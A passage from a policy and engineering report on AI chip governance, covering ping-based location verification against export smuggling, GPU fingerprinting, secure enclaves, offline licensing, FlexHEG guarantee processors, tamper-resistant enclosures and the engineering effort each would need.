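The trade groups asked Congress to let the standards institute NIST lead a technical review with industry and universities before Congress required anything. CNAS favors introducing simple location checks immediately and continuing research on the riskier mechanisms. The industry's plan has no deadline for the review and would give manufacturers little reason to hurry. A firm legal deadline would motivate manufacturers, but it might also put a poorly tested feature into chips that will run for years.

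Both plans require people who can attack an AI chip and judge the results. The industry's case is therefore an argument against recruiting engineers to install the mechanisms now, but its own proposal would still need engineers to test them.

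## Location verification: what small teams built

Location verification is a useful test of how far hardware governance can get with few engineers. By the time Congress was considering the first version of the Chip Security Act in 2025, outsiders had a working demonstration on Nvidia's H100. This was possible because most of the work takes place outside the chip, on ordinary servers and internet connections.

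The proposal to verify the location of AI chips comes largely from the researchers Brass and Aarne, who wrote IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* in April 2024. They preferred timed messages to satellite positioning because GPS signals are easy to fake and often too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Timed messages are far less precise than GPS, but they only have to show which country a chip is in.

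### A reply in five milliseconds

The check begins when a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The landmark stops the clock, then uses the chip's certificate to confirm which chip signed. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance.

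Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to go to the chip and back, each millisecond of the round trip allows for another 100 km. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A 5-millisecond reply places the chip within 500 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. The 5-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in China, but not whether it is in Kuala Lumpur or a town in Sumatra. With several landmarks in different directions, each reply time would define a circle around its landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

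If the owner held back the reply for 15 milliseconds, the total would rise to 20 and the circle would widen to 2,000 km, which just reaches Hainan. The measurement could then no longer rule out that the chip is in China, though it would not show that it is there. To appear nearer, a chip in Shenzhen would have to get its reply to Singapore in a fifth of the time light takes through fibre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that slowed replies might also attract attention, because they would give a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

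All this assumes that the key is still in the chip. With a stolen key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could pass every check with genuine response times while the processor ran in Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting this key the main security problem for remote location checks. They assume the attackers are governments, and suggest that inspectors could verify locations immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if the country lets them in.

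### Converting delay into distance

The limit of 200 km per millisecond is safe but loose. Cables bend around coastlines and routers add delays, so a chip that takes 5 milliseconds to reply is usually much nearer than 500 km. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to tighten the estimate. The landmarks first ping one another across known distances, and the results are used to draw a curve of distance against delay that covers about 95% of them. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, the one least delayed by network traffic.

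But a chip in its declared location will sometimes fall outside the curve, so the note recommends repeating the check over hours or days before accusing anyone. The curve describes ordinary internet traffic, and an owner with a private fibre line or a satellite link might beat it. Radio signals can even beat the limit for fibre, because they travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. For a 5-millisecond round trip, that raises the limit from 500 to 750 km. According to the note, such an attack would take a lot of money and specialised knowledge, and other checks might expose it.

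None of this would help a smuggler hide a chip in Shenzhen from a landmark in Singapore, but it could matter near a border. The strait between Taiwan and mainland China is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a signal takes about 1.3 milliseconds to cross it and return. The note lists the strait and the border between the two Koreas as places that need many landmarks, perhaps supplemented by authenticated satellite signals. Longview Philanthropy's call for hardware proposals asks for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 km, which is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but probably not enough to distinguish Taiwan from it.

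Network researchers have tested this half of the method fairly well. According to the design note, Kohls and Diaz located computers in Europe to within 100 km in 2022, using 80 landmarks from a network of about 3,500 computers, and another team achieved similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Both teams were locating ordinary computers on the internet, so neither result includes the time an AI chip needs to produce a signature and pass it through the host machine.

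The note draws on interviews with seven professors at universities including Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Tel Aviv. Its reference list includes work by at least four of them on locating computers or files by measuring network delay. This is a clue about staffing, because the part of the method that determines accuracy is the specialty of people who measure the internet. Their research was well under way before anyone wanted to track AI chips, and it had other purposes, such as checking where a cloud company stores its customers' data.

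### Cheap servers and uncertain budgets

IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the cost of employing two or three senior chip architects for one year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Even 100 servers would cost $2.5 million a year, so the two estimates can't describe the same system.

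The difference probably depends on whether someone installs dedicated machines or rents space on existing ones. A budget of $1 million over four years would allow $2,500 a year for each of 100 landmarks, enough to rent a modest server but with little left for staff. According to Transformer, the H100 demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs small programs on Google's computers, so its builders did not need to set up their own landmarks.

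Accuracy may suffer, because a cloud company's private network can add delays of its own. The design note therefore advises choosing data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers. A demonstration can tolerate the delays, but a regulator who has to justify an investigation would want better-placed servers. Either way, the system would cost little compared with the chips. The most expensive version, at $12.5 million a year, would cost about as much as a few hundred high-end processors.

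### What the H100 demonstration had to trust

Longview describes an initial prototype of ping-based location and says it is in touch with the developers. Transformer may be describing the same work. Neither source names the developers, gives the size of the team, or states how accurately the system located a chip. This makes it hard to check the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that small teams built some of the H100 prototypes. The demonstration does show that people outside Nvidia could combine the attestation already in an H100 with timed messages.

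Longview is more informative about what was missing. The prototype trusted the CPU, the general-purpose processor in the machine that hosts the AI chip. An AI chip normally cannot communicate over the internet by itself, so the CPU receives the landmark's message, passes it to the chip and sends back the signed reply. The machine's owner can reprogram the CPU. If the landmark measures only how quickly the CPU responds and accepts the signature separately, the owner could leave the CPU in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward the signing requests to a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark would locate the CPU instead of the chip.

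One defence is to include the signature in the timed reply, but the time spent signing then makes the chip look farther away. A signature that took 10 milliseconds to produce would add up to 1,000 km to the chip's apparent distance. The landmark could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to move the chip farther away. Longview wants to reduce latency, for example to below 5 milliseconds, and suggests two ways to avoid relying on the CPU. Nvidia's hardware could sign the messages directly, or the chip could open an encrypted channel to the landmark that the CPU carries but cannot read. According to the design note, newer products that place the CPU and the AI chip side by side also help, because they limit how far apart the owner can move them.

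Longview also says someone still has to assess how well the system resists key extraction and deliberate delays. It asks for a full prototype that works across data centres, preferably with public source code, and offers to introduce applicants to the first developers. It doesn't say that those developers tried and failed to find a hardware engineer.

A later project needed even less access. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a check that customers who rent a processor can run with ordinary permissions, so they don't have to take the cloud company's word for where it is. The check combines a fingerprint of the silicon with round-trip times from computers around the world, and rejects a claimed location if it is farther from any of those computers than the round-trip time allows. This can disprove a claimed location but can't confirm it.

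In that project, 169 computers responded. One reported a round trip of less than a millisecond from so far away that the signal would have had to travel faster than light. Its operator had most likely registered it in the wrong place. The system discarded this result because it conflicted with the others, but the error shows that landmarks need checking as well as chips. A smuggler with some influence over the landmarks could introduce such errors on purpose, and a single false circle might clear a shipment if nobody compared it with the rest.

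Lava, an Israeli security firm, used a cruder method in October 2026. It searched the internet for badly secured copies of an Nvidia monitoring tool and found 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). They included 32 B300s, an advanced model that needs a licence for export there. Lava warned that an internet address "is not definitive", since a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware sat elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* nonetheless treats the B300s' presence in China as established.

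Timing alone would not have settled the question, because the proxy could have answered the ping itself. Settling it would have required a signed and timed reply from each chip. But Lava did obtain the chips' unique identifiers, and Nvidia could presumably look up who bought them. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a registry of chips and their owners. In a case like this, a registry would be at least as useful as a ping.

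### Recognising a chip by its flaws

If the key is the weak point, one solution is to identify the chip by something nobody can copy out of it. Tee and Happel (2026) tried this with the H200 in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Wayne Tee did the work on a fellowship at Pivotal Research, and Jonathan Happel works at the enclosure start-up TamperSec.

Manufacturing leaves slight differences in the silicon of any two chips, and these affect how quickly each part of a chip responds. An AI chip contains many small processors that work in parallel. Tee and Happel wrote a program that makes these processors race repeatedly to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each processor reads shows when it reached the counter relative to the others, and the pattern over many rounds is the chip's fingerprint.

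A single fingerprint could not verify location because the owner could record it, ship the chip away and replay the recording. The program therefore takes a seed, a starting number chosen by the landmark, which changes the delays and the choice of competitors in every round, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before the sale, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. After the sale, the landmark sends one of those seeds, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the stored results.

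The researchers rented 24 H200s through vast.ai, an online marketplace for computing power. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored copies and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%.

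This is impressive for two people with rented hardware, but the sample had only 24 chips. The results do not rule out an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 failed matches each time 100,000 chips were checked. The tests also did not cover changes in temperature, ageing or a journey in a shipping container, any of which might alter the fingerprint. Tee and Happel acknowledge these gaps.

Timing looks like the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, the reply would arrive 29 milliseconds sooner. That would hide an extra 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Keeping the error below 500 km would require knowing the running time to within about 0.2%. Tee and Happel explain that the running time must be consistent and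 hard to shorten, but they report only how well the fingerprints matched.

Registration takes time too, since the landmark can use each seed only once. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight stored runs per seed, each chip would need about 100 minutes of computing before it is sold. Only the manufacturer handles every chip at that stage, and it could fit this into its factory tests.

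Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish how the relevant parts of the chip work. They used large language models to suggest ideas and write experimental code, which may partly explain how such a small team got so far. An attacker might still find a shortcut or simulate the chip well enough to answer without it. They write that finding out would probably take several rounds of attack and repair, and that proprietary knowledge of the chip would greatly help. Their fallback is to write many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who has defeated all the known ones cannot be sure what the next check will be.

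### Pings against inspectors

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of finding out where exported chips are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the analysis with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The analysis covered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and automatic location. The automatic methods included satellite positioning, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

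Only physical inspections and pings were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Every other method was judged too easy to cheat, and some were also inaccurate or impossible to verify. The current text of the Chip Security Act would nonetheless accept a trusted company's assurance that none of its chips are missing.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, presumably in part because a landmark can recheck a chip at almost no cost, while an inspector has to travel back to the building. A simulation can't show how smugglers would really respond, but the result held across so many combinations of assumptions that it doesn't depend on one particular guess about prices. It could still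 be wrong if the whole range of assumptions favored one method, for instance in how often owners defeat the check.

Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. He says they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks no one can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. CSET wants inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up on suspicious results. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and Feldgoise explains that all such totals depend on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

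### When a chip does not answer

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen has no reason to let it respond to a location check, so smuggling will usually show up as a missing response. In practice, this makes the method better at clearing honest owners than at locating smuggled chips.

A chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons. It cannot sign anything while it is without power, in a box or under repair. Firewalls normally block messages from unknown servers, so owners would have to let the landmarks' messages through, and some would get the settings wrong. The design note proposes that owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. A dishonest owner would file the same reports, so someone would have to check at least a few.

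IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, and Transformer writes that smuggling typically happens in transit. A shell company might import chips into Malaysia, relabel them and send them on without ever plugging them in. Because the chips would never have contacted a landmark, nothing would seem to have changed. A regulator could set a deadline for each exported chip's first report, but smugglers would still have a head start of several weeks.

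Patterns in which chips stop replying would help to separate smuggling from accidents. If three chips in a large data centre stop replying, they have probably broken down, but if all 2,400 chips that one reseller bought stop on the same weekend, someone should visit the building. IAPS suggests using pings as a first alarm and following up with video or an on-site inspection. CSET found that video is not secure enough, which is a reason to send a person when the shipment is large.

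Air-gapped data centres would need an alternative to pings. A speaker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one that might suit them, in which systems keep checking that their neighbours are still there. The checks don't reveal the group's exact location, but a thief would have to move the entire group to avoid detection. An inspector could confirm the location of a few machines and use them to verify the others. The checks would miss a whole shipment diverted before installation, because the neighbouring systems would all move together.

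### The work left for Nvidia's engineers

Outsiders didn't need a chip designer to place the landmarks, measure the network, calculate locations or run the comparison with inspections. They didn't need one to build a demonstration either, because Nvidia's designers had already put the key and the signing circuits into the H100 for other reasons. Tee and Happel also worked without help from the manufacturer. Most of this work required people who understand networks, cryptography or ordinary programming, and the teams whose members are known had two or three such people.

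Firmware engineers at Nvidia would have to move the signing step out of the CPU's reach and make it fast and predictable. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers he did not think it would take much work to update the chip to communicate with landmarks. IAPS estimates that a full rollout might take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Both estimates come from outside Nvidia, but they are more believable because Fleet Intelligence, according to The Standard, also uses the delay to Nvidia's servers.

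Stronger protection for the key would require chip architects and take much longer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports pings as a cheap deterrent but concedes that software and firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof circuits, which would probably need significant further research. It argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. To find out what extracting each key would cost, a hardware-security laboratory would need the right microscopes, several months and a supply of H100s it could afford to destroy.

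## Secure enclaves, enclosures and FlexHEG: what is still unbuilt

Outsiders could build a location check because most of it runs on servers far from the chip. Finding out what a chip has been computing, or stopping it, requires adding a component that the owner cannot read, replace or bypass. Of all the areas of hardware governance, this one most needs chip architects, firmware engineers and people who can break into sealed hardware. By late 2026 chip makers had greatly extended their secure enclaves, but the other mechanisms existed mainly as designs.

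### What an enclave can prove

An enclave could let a developer show an auditor which program ran on a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on ways to do this for AI training. In EQTY's system, keys in the CPU and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded first, and a temporary key signs whatever data and code the developer loads afterwards. An auditor can then check the developer's logs against the signatures.

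This is good evidence about the run inside the enclave, but the developer could still train a different model on the same chips with the protection switched off. To rule that out, the auditor would also have to know how many chips the developer had and how the chips' time was used.

Enclaves can now cover many more chips than the limit of eight on Blackwell. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. Intel has a specification that extends its CPU enclaves to attached AI chips, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses this specification to check that nobody has altered a model. Ansari's statement in April 2026 that enclaves could not yet span several AI chips was therefore already out of date. A training run on 100,000 chips would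 still fill about 1,400 of the new racks, and someone would have to combine the racks' reports into a single claim about the run.

The enclaves are much weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. Academic teams have found weaknesses in products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Daniel Genkin worked on two of the projects. In September 2026 The Hacker News reported another successful attack on Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Nvidia had never promised that its enclaves would withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

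Genkin complained that cloud customers cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". He was not thinking of export controls. Hardware-security researchers evidently test enclaves without prompting from people in AI governance, so enclave testing doesn't seem to be short of people.

### Licences and the firmware that checks them

Offline licensing would restrict the chip as well as report on it. Gabriel Kulp and his co-authors at RAND designed one version. According to Ansari, a chip under this scheme falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. Kulp and his co-authors compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already present in a processor. The H100 already counts its operations, so they proposed adding logic that reads a maximum count from the licence and enforces it. The owner could bring in a licence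 on a memory stick, so the scheme would also work in an air-gapped data centre.

Without secure boot, the owner could load firmware that leaves out the licence check. The chip also needs rollback protection, which blocks old firmware versions, because firmware Nvidia signed before it introduced licensing would still carry a valid signature.

The chip checks licences with the issuer's public key. This key isn't secret, but it must be protected from tampering, because an owner who replaced it could issue their own licences. The chip's own identity must be impossible to copy, or one licence could unlock many chips. The issuer's private signing key must stay secret, because anyone who stole it could unlock every chip in the scheme.

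Firmware is the quickest way to introduce licensing, but it may leave a single point for a physical attacker to target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes James Petrie's design, which uses thousands of small security blocks. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but only future chips could include them. Regulators can therefore have a weaker scheme fairly soon or a stronger one years later, and both depend on the manufacturer. Nobody seems to have demonstrated either on a commercial AI chip.

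### FlexHEG puts a second processor in the data path

A licence can limit how much a chip computes, but it cannot show whether the chip is running a weather forecast or a forbidden training run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are an attempt to check the computation itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), develops an idea from co-author David Dalrymple. The paper proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in an enclosure with a small extra computer called the guarantee processor.

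The guarantee processor would read the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip. It could then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train" without revealing the model or the exact figure. It could also block a run if the owner or a group of governments had configured it to enforce rules.

A separate processor is easier to trust because it is small. Nvidia will not publish the design of an AI chip, and few outsiders could check one with tens of billions of transistors anyway. Anyone could study an open-source guarantee processor, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen samples with the published design under a microscope. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) listed the absence of covert surveillance channels as a requirement. As a further precaution, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three processors from different manufacturers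 and having them vote.

If the processor only monitored the chip from outside the data path, an owner might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore place it at an "interlock", the only route by which data can enter or leave the chip. They prefer to use the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the cluster. The fastest cards carry 800 gigabits a second, can read the chip's memory directly, and already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data-centre companies can also replace them with their own, as Amazon does. The AI chip could remain a black box, so a third party might build the system without Nvidia's design files.

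Chips in the same rack exchange much of their data over faster links that bypass the network card, so the enclosure would have to contain all of those chips, or the processor would need another way to monitor that traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the H100's fast links, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, compared with 0.5% for its slower connection to the wider network.

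The processor must also check what the chip did with the data. In the most ambitious version, the developer's software reports each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to match the computing power of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If it could recheck one operation in 192 and a developer misreported 1,000 operations, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one.

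### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the total computation behind a model. A counter on each chip is not enough, because a developer could say that 80% of a data centre was answering customers' questions when all of it was training one model. Their method counts every operation that could have influenced a result, on whichever chip it took place:

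1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory. Its interlock chooses a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. The interlock adds to the count as its own chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session it knows about and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session it already has, it keeps the higher count.

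Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, B would return 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A receives "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", so it doesn't count its own operations twice and gets the correct total of 3,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a cluster of a million chips would need a log of only about 30 megabytes.

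The developer could still cheat by saving the model when a training run reached the limit, restarting the chips with their counts at zero, and loading the model again as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash of all incoming data, which could be used only after an auditor vouched for it or a waiting period passed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take at least 30 months.

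The method doesn't count all the computation chips do. If a chip generates a thousand practice problems and passes on only the best, the total may leave out the computation spent on the rest. The method also depends on an accurate count of each chip's operations, which the interlock would have to get from the chip's counters, instructions or power use.

### Who can change the rules

The "flexible" in FlexHEG refers to rules that governments or owners can update after the chips are installed. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it, perhaps three governments out of five, whereas a phone needs only the manufacturer's signature. A small change to a limit might need fewer signatures than a new rule, and an update could change the voting system itself.

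An owner who disliked a new rule might refuse to install it. Petrie and colleagues would therefore have the guarantee processor block the chip unless it received regular updates, for example every three months. This creates the same danger as the shut-off switch that Nvidia's security chief described, since governments could disable a rival's data centres by refusing to sign updates. The design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but the chip would still stop if an update expired.

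A possible compromise is a minimum set of permissions that nobody can revoke, which would keep the chip running at reduced speed. But nobody could then fix a security flaw in those permissions without the owner's consent. Engineers can build any of these voting systems, but they have no special knowledge of which governments should have a vote or how slow the reduced speed should be.

### The enclosure and its heat

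The enclosure's job depends on the promise it protects. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if a country only has to prove what its chips did in the past, because inspectors will see the damage. If the country has promised not to do something in the future, the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with capacitors that would burn out the circuits, tiny fuses throughout the chip, or a film of reactive material that would melt the chip. Only the fuses would have to be part of the original chip design.

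Sealed computers of this kind already exist. At the time of their report, four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. These devices protect small processors, but a Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which any enclosure must let out. A barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the barrier goes outside the cooler, it needs openings for air or liquid, perhaps filled with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool.

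A larger enclosure is easier to design but harder to maintain. If each chip in a sealed rack of 72 failed on average once in ten years, the rack would have a failure about every seven weeks. Opening the rack for each repair would also give an attacker repeated chances to get inside, so the builder would have to seal in spare chips.

Researchers have also tried to detect physical tampering by radio. A pair of antennas inside a standard server measures how signals travel between them, and inserting even a needle less than a millimetre thick changes the measurement. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes the method as suitable for existing machines but lists several open challenges. Petrie and Aarne add that the published tests used only metal probes. They think that governments can probably defeat the best enclosures now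 available and that nobody can say what this would cost per device.

### Four projects, 42 to 92 person-years

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of FlexHEG into four projects, which a third party could largely run in parallel.

| Project | Result | Main skills | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A tested design that existing data centres could adopt | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 person-years |
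| Trustworthy guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards and an open-source processor design | Chip design, chip analysis | 2–4 person-years for the review, 10–40 for the design |
| Accurate compute graph | A verified record of each operation and data transfer | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 20 person-years for the language and checks, about 4 for translation tools |
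| Automated guarantee checking | Programs that decide from the record whether a run followed the rules | Computer science, mathematics | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

The estimates total 42 to 92 person-years, or more if the sophisticated rules prove difficult. They don't include combining the four results into a working system. The enclosure and the processor, which need the scarcest skills, account for 14 to 54 person-years, or 5 to 18 full-time hardware engineers over three years. Grunewald counted only 10–20 people in any role in compute governance in 2023, so the field could not have staffed FlexHEG with its own people.

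Petrie and Aarne expect the whole effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Even at the middle of OpenAI's advertised pay range for a hardware security architect, 54 person-years would cost about $21 million in salaries. A funder with a budget in the upper half of Petrie and Aarne's estimate could perhaps have paid for that work.

The compute graph also needs difficult work from mathematicians and distributed-systems programmers, who are far easier to find than people who can design a tamper sensor. If each chip produced ten kilobytes of records a second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, and no single guarantee processor could store it for long. The processors would have to analyse the records jointly and keep working if some of them failed.

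### The estimates and what existed in late 2026

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one retrofitted version of FlexHEG in less than two years. By late 2026, there was no public sign of such a system. But the estimate was for how long the work would take once it began, and nobody appears to have started a project of the necessary size.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They thought this deployment would take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. If manufacturers had to build FlexHEG into their chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace the older ones at the leading edge of AI. If Nvidia started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

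In April 2026, Ansari rated FlexHEG, on-chip metering and governance-grade enclaves as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention an early FlexHEG prototype, which takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. It is a single sensor outside the chip and its data path, so most of the system remains untested.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses power measurements from Nvidia's H200 to identify what the chip is doing. The data include 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 adversarial ones, and cover 17 open models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The adversarial recordings matter because Ansari had found no systematic test of such methods against owners who disguise their work. As with location checks, a small group could do this with existing chips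 and no help from the manufacturer.

TamperSec is the company working most directly on enclosures. In its hiring notice on LessWrong, "jonathan h", presumably its founder Jonathan Happel, claimed that the product prevents even changes of a few nanometres to a chip. TamperSec does not appear to have announced a customer or published an independent test. In April 2026, another group of specialists still listed its enclosures among "proposed solutions".

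That group has suggested a way to avoid trusted processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would send an inspector hashes of all the traffic. The inspector could later choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check whether it produced the same hash. An optical splitter, a passive part with no software to corrupt, would let the operator confirm that the inspector received only hashes.

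The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not prevent the run itself. It would also leak, because AI systems do not always give exactly the same output twice, and an operator could hide tens of megabits of data a second in the variation. The inspector would also have to be sure that there was no other way out of the data centre. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, covers how to block hidden channels with equipment added later.

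Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months with fairly cheap parts. The team would need people who can program FPGAs and network equipment, but it would not need a chip maker's cooperation. The design is recent, so the device is not yet overdue.

### What held the work back

The four possible causes are a lack of engineers, money, access to chip designs, or customers. No source reports that work on FlexHEG, offline licensing or an enclosure stopped because its organisers could not find an engineer. There is better evidence for the other three causes, though much of it is also indirect.

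Lack of access is the best-documented obstacle to building anything inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect even firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers, so an outside team could not put offline licensing on an H100 without that help, however good its engineers were. Nvidia has the access, but its public objections to kill switches suggest that it does not want to add offline licensing, and the current Chip Security Act would not require it to. There is no record of anyone asking Nvidia to try RAND's design and being turned down for lack of engineers.

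Work on the guarantee processor could begin without Nvidia, on an FPGA or an existing network card, so lack of access is a weaker explanation for why it remains unbuilt. Lack of money looks more important. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple called for a publicly backed research programme, which suggests that none existed. ARIA paid for the FlexHEG reports but does not seem to have followed them with a programme to build the system, and no source explains why.

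ARIA does fund related work. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote FlexHEG, now directs its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme aims to use AI to prove mathematically that software and hardware behave as intended, which could help to verify a guarantee processor. But its May 2026 call for proposals was for cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). A different programme, Scaling Trust, offered grants for research on security among AI agents, including new ways to connect cryptography with physical hardware. The grants were £100,000 to £3 million for up to 18 months, with possible renewal (ARIA, 2026). Even the largest, about $3.9 million, would cover less than half of Petrie and Aarne's lowest estimate of FlexHEG's cost.

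The British government has also begun a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure, involving its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its topics include secure boot, attestation and stronger enclaves. *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) asked companies and universities how mature these technologies were, how far they depended on chip vendors, and who the likely customers would be. The government offered no money at that stage but planned to use the answers to shape pilot projects.

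Petrie and colleagues expected demand from AI companies that wanted to protect their models and from American export controls. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required strict security at some foreign data centres from 2026. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, a month after their report appeared. Enclaves, by contrast, had paying customers from the start, and Nvidia extended them from one chip to 72 in a few years.

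AI companies may create a market for enclosures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even against physical attacks on the hardware, and for shielded enclosures around the racks that hold the most sensitive models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes whole buildings designed to keep foreign governments from stealing models, and argues that companies can build them now with proven technology. Both designs would protect the owner from intruders, so a treaty inspector could not rely on them without changes. But engineers who learn to cool and seal a rack for an AI company will have solved much of the inspector's problem too.

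A shortage of engineers is also most plausible in work on the enclosure. That work would take as little as two person-years, and a third party could start it without access to the chip's design. When TamperSec published its hiring notice, it needed more hardware engineers than it had, and its pay was well below OpenAI's. But TamperSec didn't mention a delay in the notice and has not said publicly how long the posts stayed open.

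## Attempts to bring engineers in

An organisation that needs a tamper sensor can get engineering help without employing its designer. It can give a grant to a company or university, borrow an engineer for a few months, or pay someone to attack a finished product. Funders and policy researchers have tried or proposed all of these since 2024, and the grants are the best documented.

### Longview's call for proposals

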